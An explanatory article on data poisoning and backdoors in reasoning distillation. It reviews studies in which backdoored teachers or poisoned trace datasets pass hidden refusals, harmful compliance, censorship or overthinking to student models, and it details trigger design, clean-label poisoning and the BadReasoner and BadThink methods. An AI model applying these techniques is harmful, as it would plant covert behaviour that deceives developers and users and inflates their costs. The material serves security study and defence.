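# How poisoned behavior passes to models trained on another model's reasoning traces

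## Reasoning traces, distillation and poisoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Building one from scratch is expensive, so many developers instead collect traces from a stronger model (the teacher) and train another, usually smaller model (the student) to reproduce them. This procedure, called reasoning distillation, works well and has spread quickly, but the student learns from a great deal of text that nobody has read closely. If someone has tampered with that text or with the teacher, the student may pick up behavior its developer never wanted. Researchers have tested how often this happens, how it happens, and whether long traces carry more hidden behavior than short answers do.

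### One training example

A training example for reasoning distillation consists of a question, a trace and an answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek printed several in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model R1. One question involves a sum of square roots built from n positive numbers that add up to 17, and the task is to find the only n for which the sum's smallest possible value is a whole number.

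In the trace, the model first compares the problem to finding the shortest path up a staircase, then uses a method from calculus to get the formula √(n⁴ + 289). It writes that this result seems too simple and rechecks its steps. It then factors 289, rules out one of the two factor pairs, gets n = 12, and confirms that 12⁴ + 289 is 145 squared. The final answer is a tidy, much shorter solution that ends in 12 and omits the doubts and rechecking.

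Traces are often thousands of tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. The examples in DeepSeek's training set average 5,355 tokens, and those about programming average more than 7,400. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, wrote 711 tokens per problem in total. It solved 24.7% of the problems, while R1 solved 61.8%.

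### How one teacher yields a family of models

DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards it, mainly for correct final answers. To build a dataset for further training, the company had an intermediate version of R1 attempt many problems several times each and kept only the correct responses. It also threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which the company added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.

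DeepSeek then trained six open models on the whole set: four from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama family, with 8 and 70 billion. Each model went through the data two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The method is appealing because the students performed well. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%. Even the smallest student solved 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

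DeepSeek's filters test whether the answer is right and whether the text is readable, so a trace that reaches the right answer in clean English would pass, whatever else it contained.

By the middle of 2026 the largest developers had partly moved on to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of training on text the teacher wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for mathematics, programming and other fields, then merging more than ten of them into one student by on-policy distillation. This step replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the multi-teacher version to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model released in January 2026, and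 attribute its rise partly to a problem with mixed training, where gains in one skill start to weaken another. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that the teachers are now often no bigger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, each trained further in one field.

The older method is still in use. Lambert and Timbers note that Microsoft merged the specialist models behind its MAI-Thinking-1 by training on their traces. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) say in *Thought-Transfer* that fine-tuning on the text remains the dominant approach among people who build on public trace datasets.

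### What the student sees

The method DeepSeek used for its six students is supervised fine-tuning: further training in which a model learns to reproduce given texts token by token. Write *q* for the question, *c*₁ to *c*_T for the tokens of the trace, and *r*₁ to *r*_A for the tokens of the answer. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one example

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(c_t \mid q, c_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{u=1}^{A}\log p_\theta(r_u \mid q, c, r_{<u})$$

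Here θ stands for the student's parameters, and *p*_θ is the probability the student assigns to the token that comes next, given everything before it. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts θ to make the teacher's tokens more likely. The question serves only as context, so the student does not learn to write questions.

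The training loss weights every token equally, so most of it usually comes from the trace. The formula doesn't distinguish tokens that solve the problem from habit, padding or inserted text. If someone inserts a product recommendation into the middle of a derivation, the student learns to reproduce it in the same way it learns the derivation.

This is sequence distillation: the student sees only the text the teacher wrote. The teacher, however, computes more than it writes. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for DeepSeek-V4 means about 128,000 of them, and then draws one. In logit distillation the student learns to match the whole list. A common form of the loss adds up, over all positions, the gap between the teacher's distribution *p*_T and the student's:

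$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text so far and *v* runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose at some position the teacher assigns a 90% probability to "so", 9% to "wait" and 0.1% to a word that would begin a refusal. Under sequence distillation, the student trains on a single sampled word, most likely "so", and the refusal word is sampled only about once in a thousand times. Under logit distillation, the student trains on all three probabilities every time. A tendency that almost never appears in the teacher's text can therefore reach the student through the probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) bases its comparison of the two methods on this difference.

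A developer can use sequence distillation with any service that shows its output text, but logit distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which generally requires having the model itself. The distilled Qwen and Llama models came from sequence distillation.

On-policy distillation, in the form DeepSeek-V4 uses, is logit distillation on text the student has written. For teachers *E*₁ to *E*_N with weights *w*ᵢ, DeepSeek minimizes

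$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{E_i}\right)$$

*D*_KL is the same measure of the gap between two distributions, taken in the other direction, so the student is penalized most for putting probability where the teacher puts little. Many developers save computation by comparing only the probabilities of the token the student sampled. DeepSeek found that shortcut noisy and compared probabilities across the full vocabulary. Neither method produces a file of teacher-written traces to inspect.

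### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker often plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. A trigger can be an odd string of characters, an ordinary phrase or a topic. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that a backdoored model typically performs as well as before when the trigger is absent. Ordinary testing therefore tends to miss the backdoor.

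Research on this subject often reports two percentages, the poisoning rate and the attack success rate. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered, so 30 altered examples in a dataset of 1,000 make a rate of 3%. The attack success rate is the share of test questions containing the trigger on which the student, after training, shows the planted behavior. If the behavior appears on 140 of 200 such questions, the rate is 70%.

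In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) distilled a backdoored teacher into an initially clean student and report attack success rates of up to 70% in the student at a poisoning rate of only 3%.

An attack success rate has to be compared with a baseline, such as how often the student shows the behavior without the trigger. If the same 200 questions without the trigger produce the behavior twice, the student has a backdoor, but if they produce it 130 times, the student behaves badly in general and the trigger adds little. Mansurov and colleagues, whose planted behavior was refusing to answer, therefore ran every prompt with and without the trigger. They also tested the students before distillation and found that two models from Google's Gemma family already refused 1.5% of the prompts containing the trigger, so a small success rate may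 reflect behavior the student had before distillation.

### Three routes to the student

Early attacks on reasoning worked through the prompt at run time. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) planted a false reasoning step in the prompt's worked examples and reached an average attack success rate of 97.0% on GPT-4 without changing its training data or parameters. Most attacks on the traces in training data followed in 2025, though Hu and colleagues list two from 2024.

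Manipulated reasoning can get into a student through a compromised teacher. Someone has planted a backdoor in the teacher, or the teacher has acquired a bad trait some other way, and the student's developer does not know. The developer asks the teacher ordinary questions and trains the student on the unedited responses. Mansurov and colleagues call this a supply-chain problem because distillation passes on a teacher's abilities without revealing the data behind them, which also helps keep a flaw hidden. Much depends on whether the flaw appears in the responses the developer collects. If none of the questions contains the backdoor's trigger, every trace may be normal.

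On-policy distillation changes the risk of passing on a backdoor, because the student learns directly from the teacher's probabilities. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that this method passed backdoors to students substantially more strongly than conventional distillation did, even when the trigger appeared only very rarely in training.

A third party can also poison a shared dataset of traces from a sound teacher. Developers publish collections of traces on sites such as Hugging Face, and some collections are downloaded tens of thousands of times a month. In the study by Chaudhari and colleagues, the attacker takes a harmless collection, rewrites some of the traces and uploads the result. The attacker doesn't need access to the teacher or the training run, and needs to know little more than that people will fine-tune on the data. This is called clean-label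 poisoning because the questions and the correct final answers are unchanged. Checking the answers, the easiest test a user can run, therefore doesn't reveal the change. Users would have to examine the traces themselves, which are thousands of tokens each. That is slow for a person and takes a lot of computation even for a program.

Poisoning may not require a third party, since the teacher's owner can alter the traces itself. A company that sells access to a reasoning model has reason to object when competitors train on its output. It can change the traces it shows so that customers still get good answers, but a student trained on the traces learns less, or learns something the company can later recognize. The motive is defensive, and the competitor might be breaking the terms of service, but this is technically still poisoning because the company edits the reasoning to change the model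 that learns from it.

Users are more likely to notice poisoning in some of these cases than in others. Someone who suspects a public dataset can look for an earlier copy and compare the two. This doesn't work with a compromised teacher, because its traces are exactly what it wrote, or with a company that edits its traces before showing them, because it keeps the originals private. Some developers avoid outside teachers. Microsoft AI (2026) states that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from third-party models. This removes the risk from a compromised third-party teacher, but a flaw in one of Microsoft's own specialist models could still pass through the traces it wrote.

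## Backdoored teachers and what students learn from clean prompts

If none of the prompts used for distillation contains the trigger, a backdoored teacher answers all of them normally. Mansurov and colleagues tested whether the student still picks up the backdoor, and compared this with whether it picks up the teacher's knowledge of a benchmark that the teacher had trained on. Unlike a backdoor, which depends on its trigger, this knowledge is a broad property that affects the teacher's output to some degree on any prompt.

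### One experiment, four ways of distilling

The teachers were two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. The researchers used each to train a fresh copy of the same model and a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B. To plant the backdoor, they fine-tuned each teacher on about 1,000 instructions. Half contained a trigger and were paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and the other half were ordinary. They did this separately for four triggers: a made-up word, two five-digit numbers, and a set of three common words scattered through the prompt. The three-word trigger follows a design from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025).

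The distillation prompts were either 3,000 everyday questions from Dolly, a public set of human-written instructions, or 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers. The number lists were included because of earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. With each set of prompts, some students learned from the teacher's text alone (sequence distillation) and others from its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position (logit distillation).

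The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to judge whether each student response was a refusal. Its judgments matched human labels on 98% of 50 sampled responses. A simple search for the planted sentence would have missed the effect, because the students that had learned to refuse worded their refusals differently, and none of the students' responses contained the sentence.

The teachers refused 98.5 to 100% of the prompts containing their trigger. Students trained on text refused 1.7% on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for the same models before distillation. Students trained on probabilities averaged 20.5%. The three-word trigger passed best, with these refusal rates on triggered prompts:

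| Student | Before distillation | Text, number lists | Text, everyday questions | Probabilities, number lists | Probabilities, everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

The other triggers passed less well through everyday questions but still reached 41.5 to 46.0% in Gemma-4B. The researchers had guessed that a numeric trigger would pass more easily through number lists, but the evidence is mixed. One of the two numeric triggers reached 35.0% in Gemma-4B this way, while in Qwen3-0.6B neither did much better than the made-up word.

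In 14 of the 60 refusals that Mansurov and colleagues examined from Qwen3-1.7B students, the response gave the trigger itself as the reason, sometimes calling it a likely typo. A user could easily mistake such a reply for sensible input checking. The experiment compared triggered prompts only with clean ones, not with prompts containing another stray string, so it's unclear exactly what the students learned. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Inherited or Learned?*, using a similar planted refusal. Their Qwen teachers, trained with a trigger at random positions, refused 96% of prompts containing the trigger and 51% of prompts containing an unrelated string of the same length. Some of Mansurov and colleagues' students may likewise have learned to refuse anything that looks out of place.

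### Benchmark knowledge passed much more easily

For the broad property, the researchers trained teachers on either GPQA, a very difficult multiple-choice science test, or ARC-Challenge, a school-level one. They then distilled through the same four channels, and no test question appeared in the students' training data.

Gemma-4B's GPQA score rose from 29.29% to 35.86% after it learned from its teacher's answers to everyday questions. Text worked as well as probabilities. Even number lists in text form raised the four students' average by 3.2 points. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50.00% to 57.25% with text answers to everyday questions and to 56.31% with number lists.

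Any further training might raise a score, so the researchers repeated the distillation into Qwen3-0.6B with a clean teacher, one that had not trained on either test. On ARC-Challenge, its students scored between 47% and 52%, while students of a benchmark-trained teacher scored between 55% and 57%. On GPQA, the clean teacher's answers to everyday questions did not improve students' scores, while the benchmark-trained teacher's answers raised them by 3.5 to 5.1 points. The clean teacher's number lists, however, raised GPQA scores by 2 points, and the benchmark-trained teacher's lists raised them by only 1.0 to 1.5 points more.

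The GPQA test had 198 questions, so 1.5 points is three questions, and Gemma-4B's improvement is 13 questions. Most conditions were run only once. Gemma-4B also got one fewer question right after learning from probabilities on number lists, so the transfer did not occur in every condition. The ARC-Challenge results for the Qwen students are stronger evidence, since the gains are larger and the teacher had not trained on the test questions, whereas the GPQA teacher had trained on all 198. The Gemma students barely changed on ARC-Challenge, but their teacher had no improvement to pass on, since it scored 88.57% after its benchmark training and the original model had scored 89.42%.

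### Why the backdoor left so little in the text

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions in whatever it writes, while a backdoor leaves them almost alone wherever the trigger is absent. One can put this in terms of the model before fine-tuning, *p*₀, and the teacher after it, *p*_T. For a prompt *x*, the average evidence that one response *y* carries about the fine-tuning is

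$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden keeps the rate of poisoned behavior on clean prompts close to zero, but someone training a model on a benchmark has no reason to do so.

Logit distillation can still pick up a very small difference. Suppose the backdoor raises the chance that an ordinary reply opens with a refusal from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000. A set of 3,000 responses will probably contain no refusals, but the teacher's logits will include the raised probability at the start of every response.

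Even here, the text may have carried some information about the backdoor. On triggered prompts, Gemma-4B initially gave each token of the planted refusal a probability of about 4%. This rose to about 25% after training on the teacher's text answers to everyday questions, and to about 56% after training on the teacher's probabilities. However, the researchers ran no clean-teacher control for the backdoor, so training on any teacher's answers might have produced part of the rise.

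If the explanation is right, enough text should eventually pass on a backdoor too, and Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that it can. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then had it continue lists of numbers. Students that started from the same base model and learned the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. Another student was trained only on text, using 4.5 million lists, 1,500 times as many examples as Mansurov and colleagues used. It first showed the behavior after about 3.4 million training examples, peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. This was a single run, but it means that the near-zero results for text, which came from a few thousand examples, may not hold for a few million.

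### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues first took six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored. They distilled each into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. The trigger was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%, while no student exceeded 5.7%. In three of the six cases, the student complied no more often with the trigger than without it. Five of the teachers had fairly weak backdoors, but even the strongest backdoor's success rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

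The researchers attribute this to the choice of trigger. Attackers normally pick rare strings so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and the strings used in these six models were rare or absent in Alpaca. The student was therefore never trained on the probabilities the teacher produces when a trigger is present.

One backdoor design uses a trigger made of several words that are each common in the data a developer is likely to distill on but seldom occur together. The teacher shows the planted behavior only when all the words are present, so its responses during distillation look normal. Each word alone still slightly raises the teacher's probability of producing the planted behavior. The student learns these small increases from thousands of examples, and when all the words appear in one prompt, their combined effect can be enough to produce the behavior.

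With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student, a trigger designed for the Alpaca dataset had an attack success rate of 23.9% on harmful requests to the student. Without the trigger, the student complied with only 1.9% of the same requests. When the attacker prepared triggers for several datasets at once, the attack success rate reached 59.9% in a student distilled on one of them. A harmless planted behavior, answering in French, passed to the student more easily, at a rate of 62.8%.

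All three trigger words appeared together in 128 Alpaca instructions. To test whether these examples caused the transfer, the researchers removed every instruction containing any of the words, then put them back in groups. Most of the transfer came from instructions with exactly one of the three words, as the explanation predicts.

The attacker did not always need to know the exact dataset. The French backdoor designed for Alpaca reached 50.2% in a student distilled on programming instructions, though only 10.6% in one distilled on mathematics. It also passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from a different company, at 68.6%. When the harmful-request backdoor was tested across the same two models, the Mistral student complied with about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so it had become less safe in general instead of acquiring the backdoor.

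The attack requires that the student's developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, and that the attacker controls the teacher's training and can guess roughly what prompts the developer will use. Text alone was not enough in the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, where students trained on text had refusal rates of 0 to 3% with the same trigger design.

Studies disagree about whether rare triggers pass to students. De Muri and colleagues found that they hardly do, even when the student trains on the teacher's output probabilities. Sumit and colleagues got the same result in three model families when no distillation prompt contained the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues, however, found that a made-up trigger word reached a 41.5% success rate in Gemma-4B. Scoring could explain part of the gap. Sumit and colleagues counted a response only if it began with the exact planted refusal,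 and under a similar exact-match rule, all of Mansurov and colleagues' students would have scored zero. The planted behaviors also differed, and a safety-trained model refuses far more readily than it complies with a harmful request. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

An attacker can also prepare a teacher so that inspecting it reveals little. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built backdoors that stay dormant in the teacher and become active only in the student, after distillation on clean data.

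### When some prompts do contain the trigger

The teacher's text passes on the backdoor much more effectively when the trigger appears in the prompts, because the teacher then writes out the planted behavior. Sumit and colleagues put a rare string at the end of 150 of 3,000 prompts. Their smallest student, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, refused 62% of triggered test prompts after training on the teacher's text and 95% after training on text and probabilities together. When only 60 prompts contained the string, the Qwen student did not learn the backdoor, even when trained on both text and probabilities.

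*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* compares the methods when 2% of the prompts contain the trigger and the planted behavior is harmful replies. A Llama student reached an attack success rate of 56.7% when trained on text and 61.7% when trained on probabilities for the same text, a difference well within the variation between runs. On-policy distillation reached 89.2%. Training on text alone therefore transferred most of the backdoor behavior that ordinary logit distillation did. The large advantage that Mansurov and colleagues found for probabilities applies to clean prompts.

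A backdoored teacher may not be necessary in this situation. Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts with human-written responses, adding the planted refusal to the 150 triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well as they had from the teacher. Checking the teacher would therefore not stop an attacker who can insert complete examples into a dataset.

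### What is missing is a test with long traces

The students in these experiments learned from short texts. Mansurov and colleagues limited their backdoor training examples to 512 tokens, and Sumit and colleagues used teacher models that wrote at most 128 tokens per response. De Muri and colleagues distilled ordinary chat models. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in a reasoning model, distills it through long traces written for clean prompts, and then tests the student for the backdoor.

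Long traces could matter simply because they contain much more text. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples come to roughly 4 billion tokens, more than 2,500 times as many as 3,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each could contain. Dubiński and colleagues' result suggests that a backdoor too weak to pass through a small dataset might pass through a very large one. But DeepSeek's students came from different model families than their teacher, and this kind of transfer seems to need a shared base model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, the skill passed through unrelated text to a Qwen student but not to a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family.

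The closest real case is R1, which avoids many questions that are politically sensitive in China. *R1dacted* (2025) describes a set of 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors but three other models do not treat as unsafe. R1 typically leaves its trace empty on such prompts and gives a stock answer favorable to China, though it sometimes refuses. Its six distilled students censored only 0.15 to 0.30% of the same prompts.

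That fits the findings for text and clean prompts, since the behavior depends on the topic and most of DeepSeek's distillation data concerned reasoning problems. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because outsiders cannot check how many censored responses the data contained. The data may have included a few. In one example, a student model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its trace, then refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square.

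Training on traces can still pass on this behavior, even though these students showed low rates of it. *R1dacted* added 30 censored responses about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the mixture. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores changed little. The censorship also spread to other sensitive topics.

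CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that a different conditional flaw did reach a distilled model. In one test, R1 wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time normally, but 27.2% of the time when its instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike says its findings largely hold for the 70-billion-parameter Llama student also, often in more extreme form. It gives no figures for how often that student's code was vulnerable when the instructions mentioned such topics, so it is hard to judge how much of the flaw came from R1's traces.

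## Backdoors that make a model overthink

A backdoor can make a model overthink, meaning that it reasons far longer than the problem needs without giving a better answer. The user still gets a correct reply, but somebody pays for the extra tokens and waits for them. The backdoor is harder to notice than a planted refusal, which is visible in the answer. Reasoning models are an obvious target because their traces vary so much in length that a long one isn't suspicious in itself.

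Earlier versions of this attack were cruder. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, describes a poisoning method that made a language model write without end when the trigger appeared. It had a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate below 1%. Endless output is easy to notice, and two later papers describe attempts to plant reasoning that runs long but still reaches the right answer.

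### BadReasoner: more triggers, more steps

In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor whose strength the attacker can adjust. The trigger is an uncommon word added to the question, and the number of times it appears determines how many redundant steps the trace contains.

To make the training data, the researchers took questions with correct worked solutions and had a DeepSeek chat model extend each solution by exactly one or two steps. An added step might recheck the arithmetic, try another method or elaborate on something already settled. Each altered trace begins with the correct solution, so the extra text comes after the problem is solved, and the researchers told the chat model to finish with the correct answer.

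The training set had 100 clean examples, 100 with the trigger once and one extra step, and 100 with the trigger twice and two extra steps, so two-thirds of the data was poisoned.

At the end of a solution, the model either closes the trace or starts another check. If every training example continued with another check, the model could lower its loss by always continuing, and it would overthink on every question. The clean examples penalize this because their traces stop once the problem is solved. The number of trigger words is then the best available predictor of how many checks follow. Yi and colleagues give this contrast between clean and poisoned examples as their explanation, but they kept 100 clean examples in every poisoned training set, so they did not test what happens without them.

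They planted the backdoor in five reasoning models: DeepSeek's distilled Qwen students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two other open models, Marco-o1 and QwQ-32B. The tests were 100 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and CoT-Flan (common sense and logic). As a control, they trained the same models on the original versions of the 300 examples. These are the average output lengths and accuracies of two of the backdoored models:

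| Model and benchmark | No trigger | Trigger once | Trigger twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, GSM8K | 135 tokens, 66% | 315 tokens, 76% | 458 tokens, 80% |
| 7B student, MATH-500 | 254 tokens, 45% | 704 tokens, 61% | 859 tokens, 64% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 162 tokens, 87% | 313 tokens, 87% | 424 tokens, 88% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 269 tokens, 49% | 759 tokens, 78% | 891 tokens, 78% |

Across all models and benchmarks, outputs were about three to six times as long as the control's when the trigger appeared twice. Output length increased with the number of triggers, but not proportionally. On MATH-500, the first trigger word added 450 tokens to the 7B student's output and the second added only 155. In another run, the researchers trained models on up to three repetitions of the trigger and tested them with four. The outputs kept growing, so the models had learned something more general than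 a separate response for each count.

Without the trigger, the backdoored models behaved much like the controls. Their accuracy was within seven points of the control's in 13 of 15 comparisons and more than seven points higher in the other two. Average output length changed by at most 37 tokens, which is small for a mathematics problem but large for CoT-Flan. QwQ-32B's untriggered output there grew from 50 tokens to 87, so the backdoor had some effect on ordinary questions too.

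On MATH-500, the triggered models beat the controls by 20 to 36 points in accuracy, which is odd for an attack meant to waste effort. Yi and colleagues attribute the gains to the known benefit of longer reasoning, but the training data suggests another explanation. Most of the original solutions were under 500 tokens, and after training on them the models answered untriggered MATH-500 questions in about 230 to 270 tokens, which is very short for models built to reason at length. The trigger may have restored some of the reasoning that the short examples had trained away. QwQ-32B on GSM8K is a clearer example of overthinking, since its output grew from 162 tokens to 424 and its accuracy barely changed.

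The backdoor took few examples to plant and was hard to remove. Adding 20 altered examples at each strength to 100 clean ones was enough to make the 7B student write more for two trigger words than for one. A standing instruction to answer concisely did not suppress the effect, and the 7B student's output still grew from 139 tokens to 386. Further training on 100 new clean examples did not suppress it either, though that is a small amount of retraining.

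### BadThink: a long preamble

*BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can alter part of a fine-tuning dataset and nothing else. Each altered trace begins with a very long block of general remarks about how to approach a problem, without any actual steps of the solution. The original trace and answer follow unchanged, which is meant to keep the answer correct.

GPT-4o wrote candidate blocks, scored them for fluency and similarity to the dataset's real traces, and revised the best ones over three rounds. The trigger is an instruction in stilted English that a user could plausibly write but rarely would.

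The researchers altered 30% of a 500-example training set and fine-tuned six models on it: four of DeepSeek's Qwen students and two other 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. They counted the attack as successful when the triggered trace was more than twice as long as the clean one, which happened nearly every time. With the longer of their two blocks, they report these results:

| Model | MATH-500 length | MATH-500 accuracy change | GSM8K length | GSM8K accuracy change |
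|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | 17.6× | −37.1 | 62.6× | −81.7 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B | 14.9× | −8.4 | 63.9× | −5.3 |
| OpenR1-Qwen, 7B | 10.7× | −9.1 | 51.3× | −26.7 |
| Light-R1-DS, 7B | 16.4× | −23.1 | 57.4× | −85.7 |
| DeepSeek student, 14B | 17.1× | 0.0 | 54.8× | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek student, 32B | 12.1× | −7.7 | 59.6× | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract reports a more than 17-fold increase on MATH-500. That figure is correct for two of the six models in this comparison, but the average is about 15-fold, or about 9.5-fold with the shorter block. On the harder AIME problems, the increase was only about fivefold.

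Most of this variation between benchmarks could come from simple arithmetic. If a clean trace has *L* tokens and the block adds *B* more, the trace becomes longer by a factor of

$$\frac{L+B}{L} = 1 + \frac{B}{L}$$

Liu and colleagues give the longer block's length as 40,000, but variously call the unit words, characters and tokens. Only characters fit, because training cut examples off at 16,384 tokens. Forty thousand characters of English is about 10,000 tokens, which matches the length they give for a typical triggered response. A block of that size would lengthen a 160-token trace 64-fold, a 600-token trace 18-fold and a 2,500-token trace fivefold. The same block would therefore produce larger multiples wherever normal traces are short, though the researchers attribute the larger multiples on GSM8K to its short, loosely structured questions, which they believe invite open-ended reasoning.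 *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* similarly notes that when an attack runs until the output limit, the reported multiple depends mainly on that limit and on the normal length.

The negative accuracy figures are almost certainly losses, although the formula in the paper's appendix would make them gains. If they were gains, the 1.5B student could have solved at most 18% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K before the attack, and Light-R1-DS at most 14%, which is implausibly low for models trained on mathematics. On GSM8K, the trigger destroyed most of the accuracy of two models and more than a quarter of a third model's, while the 14B and 32B students lost nothing. Liu and colleagues blame the length of the traces and recommend shorter blocks for small models. A user of one of the badly affected models would notice wrong answers long before anyone looked at the token count.

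Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than seven points in every model trained with the longer block. But Liu and colleagues used only 15 test inputs per model and benchmark, so a single question is worth about seven points. After the runs, they also removed traces they considered outliers or degenerate. The lengthening is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample, but the evidence that answers stay correct is weaker, even for the larger models.

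### Repeating the trace instead

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues lengthened traces by repeating the original reasoning several times, with a short linking phrase between copies, and tested this on the 7B student. Three copies made its MATH-500 traces only 1.7 times as long and six copies 2.8 times, but nine copies made them 37 times as long and lowered accuracy by 20 points. The model had probably learned to keep repeating itself and often failed to stop, since writing nine copies would make traces only about nine times as long. The written block made the same model's traces 15 times as long with a smaller loss of accuracy, so it is easier for an attacker to control.

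Repetition is also easier to detect. A simple classifier, using six features such as vocabulary diversity and sentence length, separated repeated traces from clean ones with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for traces with the written block. Guessing would give 50%. The two accuracies match 8/9 and 6/9, so the test set may have been as small as nine traces, and the difference could be only two traces. The classifier did not use total length, although that is the most obvious change in a trace that has grown by 10,000 tokens. If the poisoned examples all share one block, as the method's definition implies, anyone who searches the dataset for duplicated passages should find it.

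Raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 40% made little difference. The attack succeeded every time on both the 7B and 32B students, and the 7B student's traces were already 17 times as long at the 10% rate. Liu and colleagues did not test rates below 10%, which is 50 examples.

### What the extra tokens cost

Suppose a model normally answers in 2,000 tokens and 1% of requests set off a 17-fold increase. Out of 100,000 requests, 99,000 use 198 million tokens as usual, and the other 1,000 use 34,000 tokens each, or 34 million in total. The service produces 232 million tokens instead of 200 million. In general, if a share *f* of requests becomes *m* times as long, output grows by a factor of

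$$1 + f(m-1) = 1 + 0.01 \times 16 = 1.16$$

At $10 per million output tokens, the output bill rises from $2,000 to $2,320, or 16%. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, note that Anthropic typically charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token. At that ratio, the total bill rises by 15% when charges for 500-token prompts are included.

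Even this probably overstates the effect, because the 17-fold increase came from traces much shorter than 2,000 tokens. Adding a 10,000-token block to a 2,000-token answer makes it six times as long and raises the output bill by 5%. A BadReasoner-style attack that makes answers three and a half times as long would add 2.5%. Many operators could miss changes this small among ordinary fluctuations in use.

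An operator can also limit the loss by capping output length. If the cap is 16,000 tokens, no answer can grow more than eightfold, and the original 16% increase becomes at most 7%. But BadThink's block comes before the solution, so a response that hits the cap may end before the model has solved the problem.

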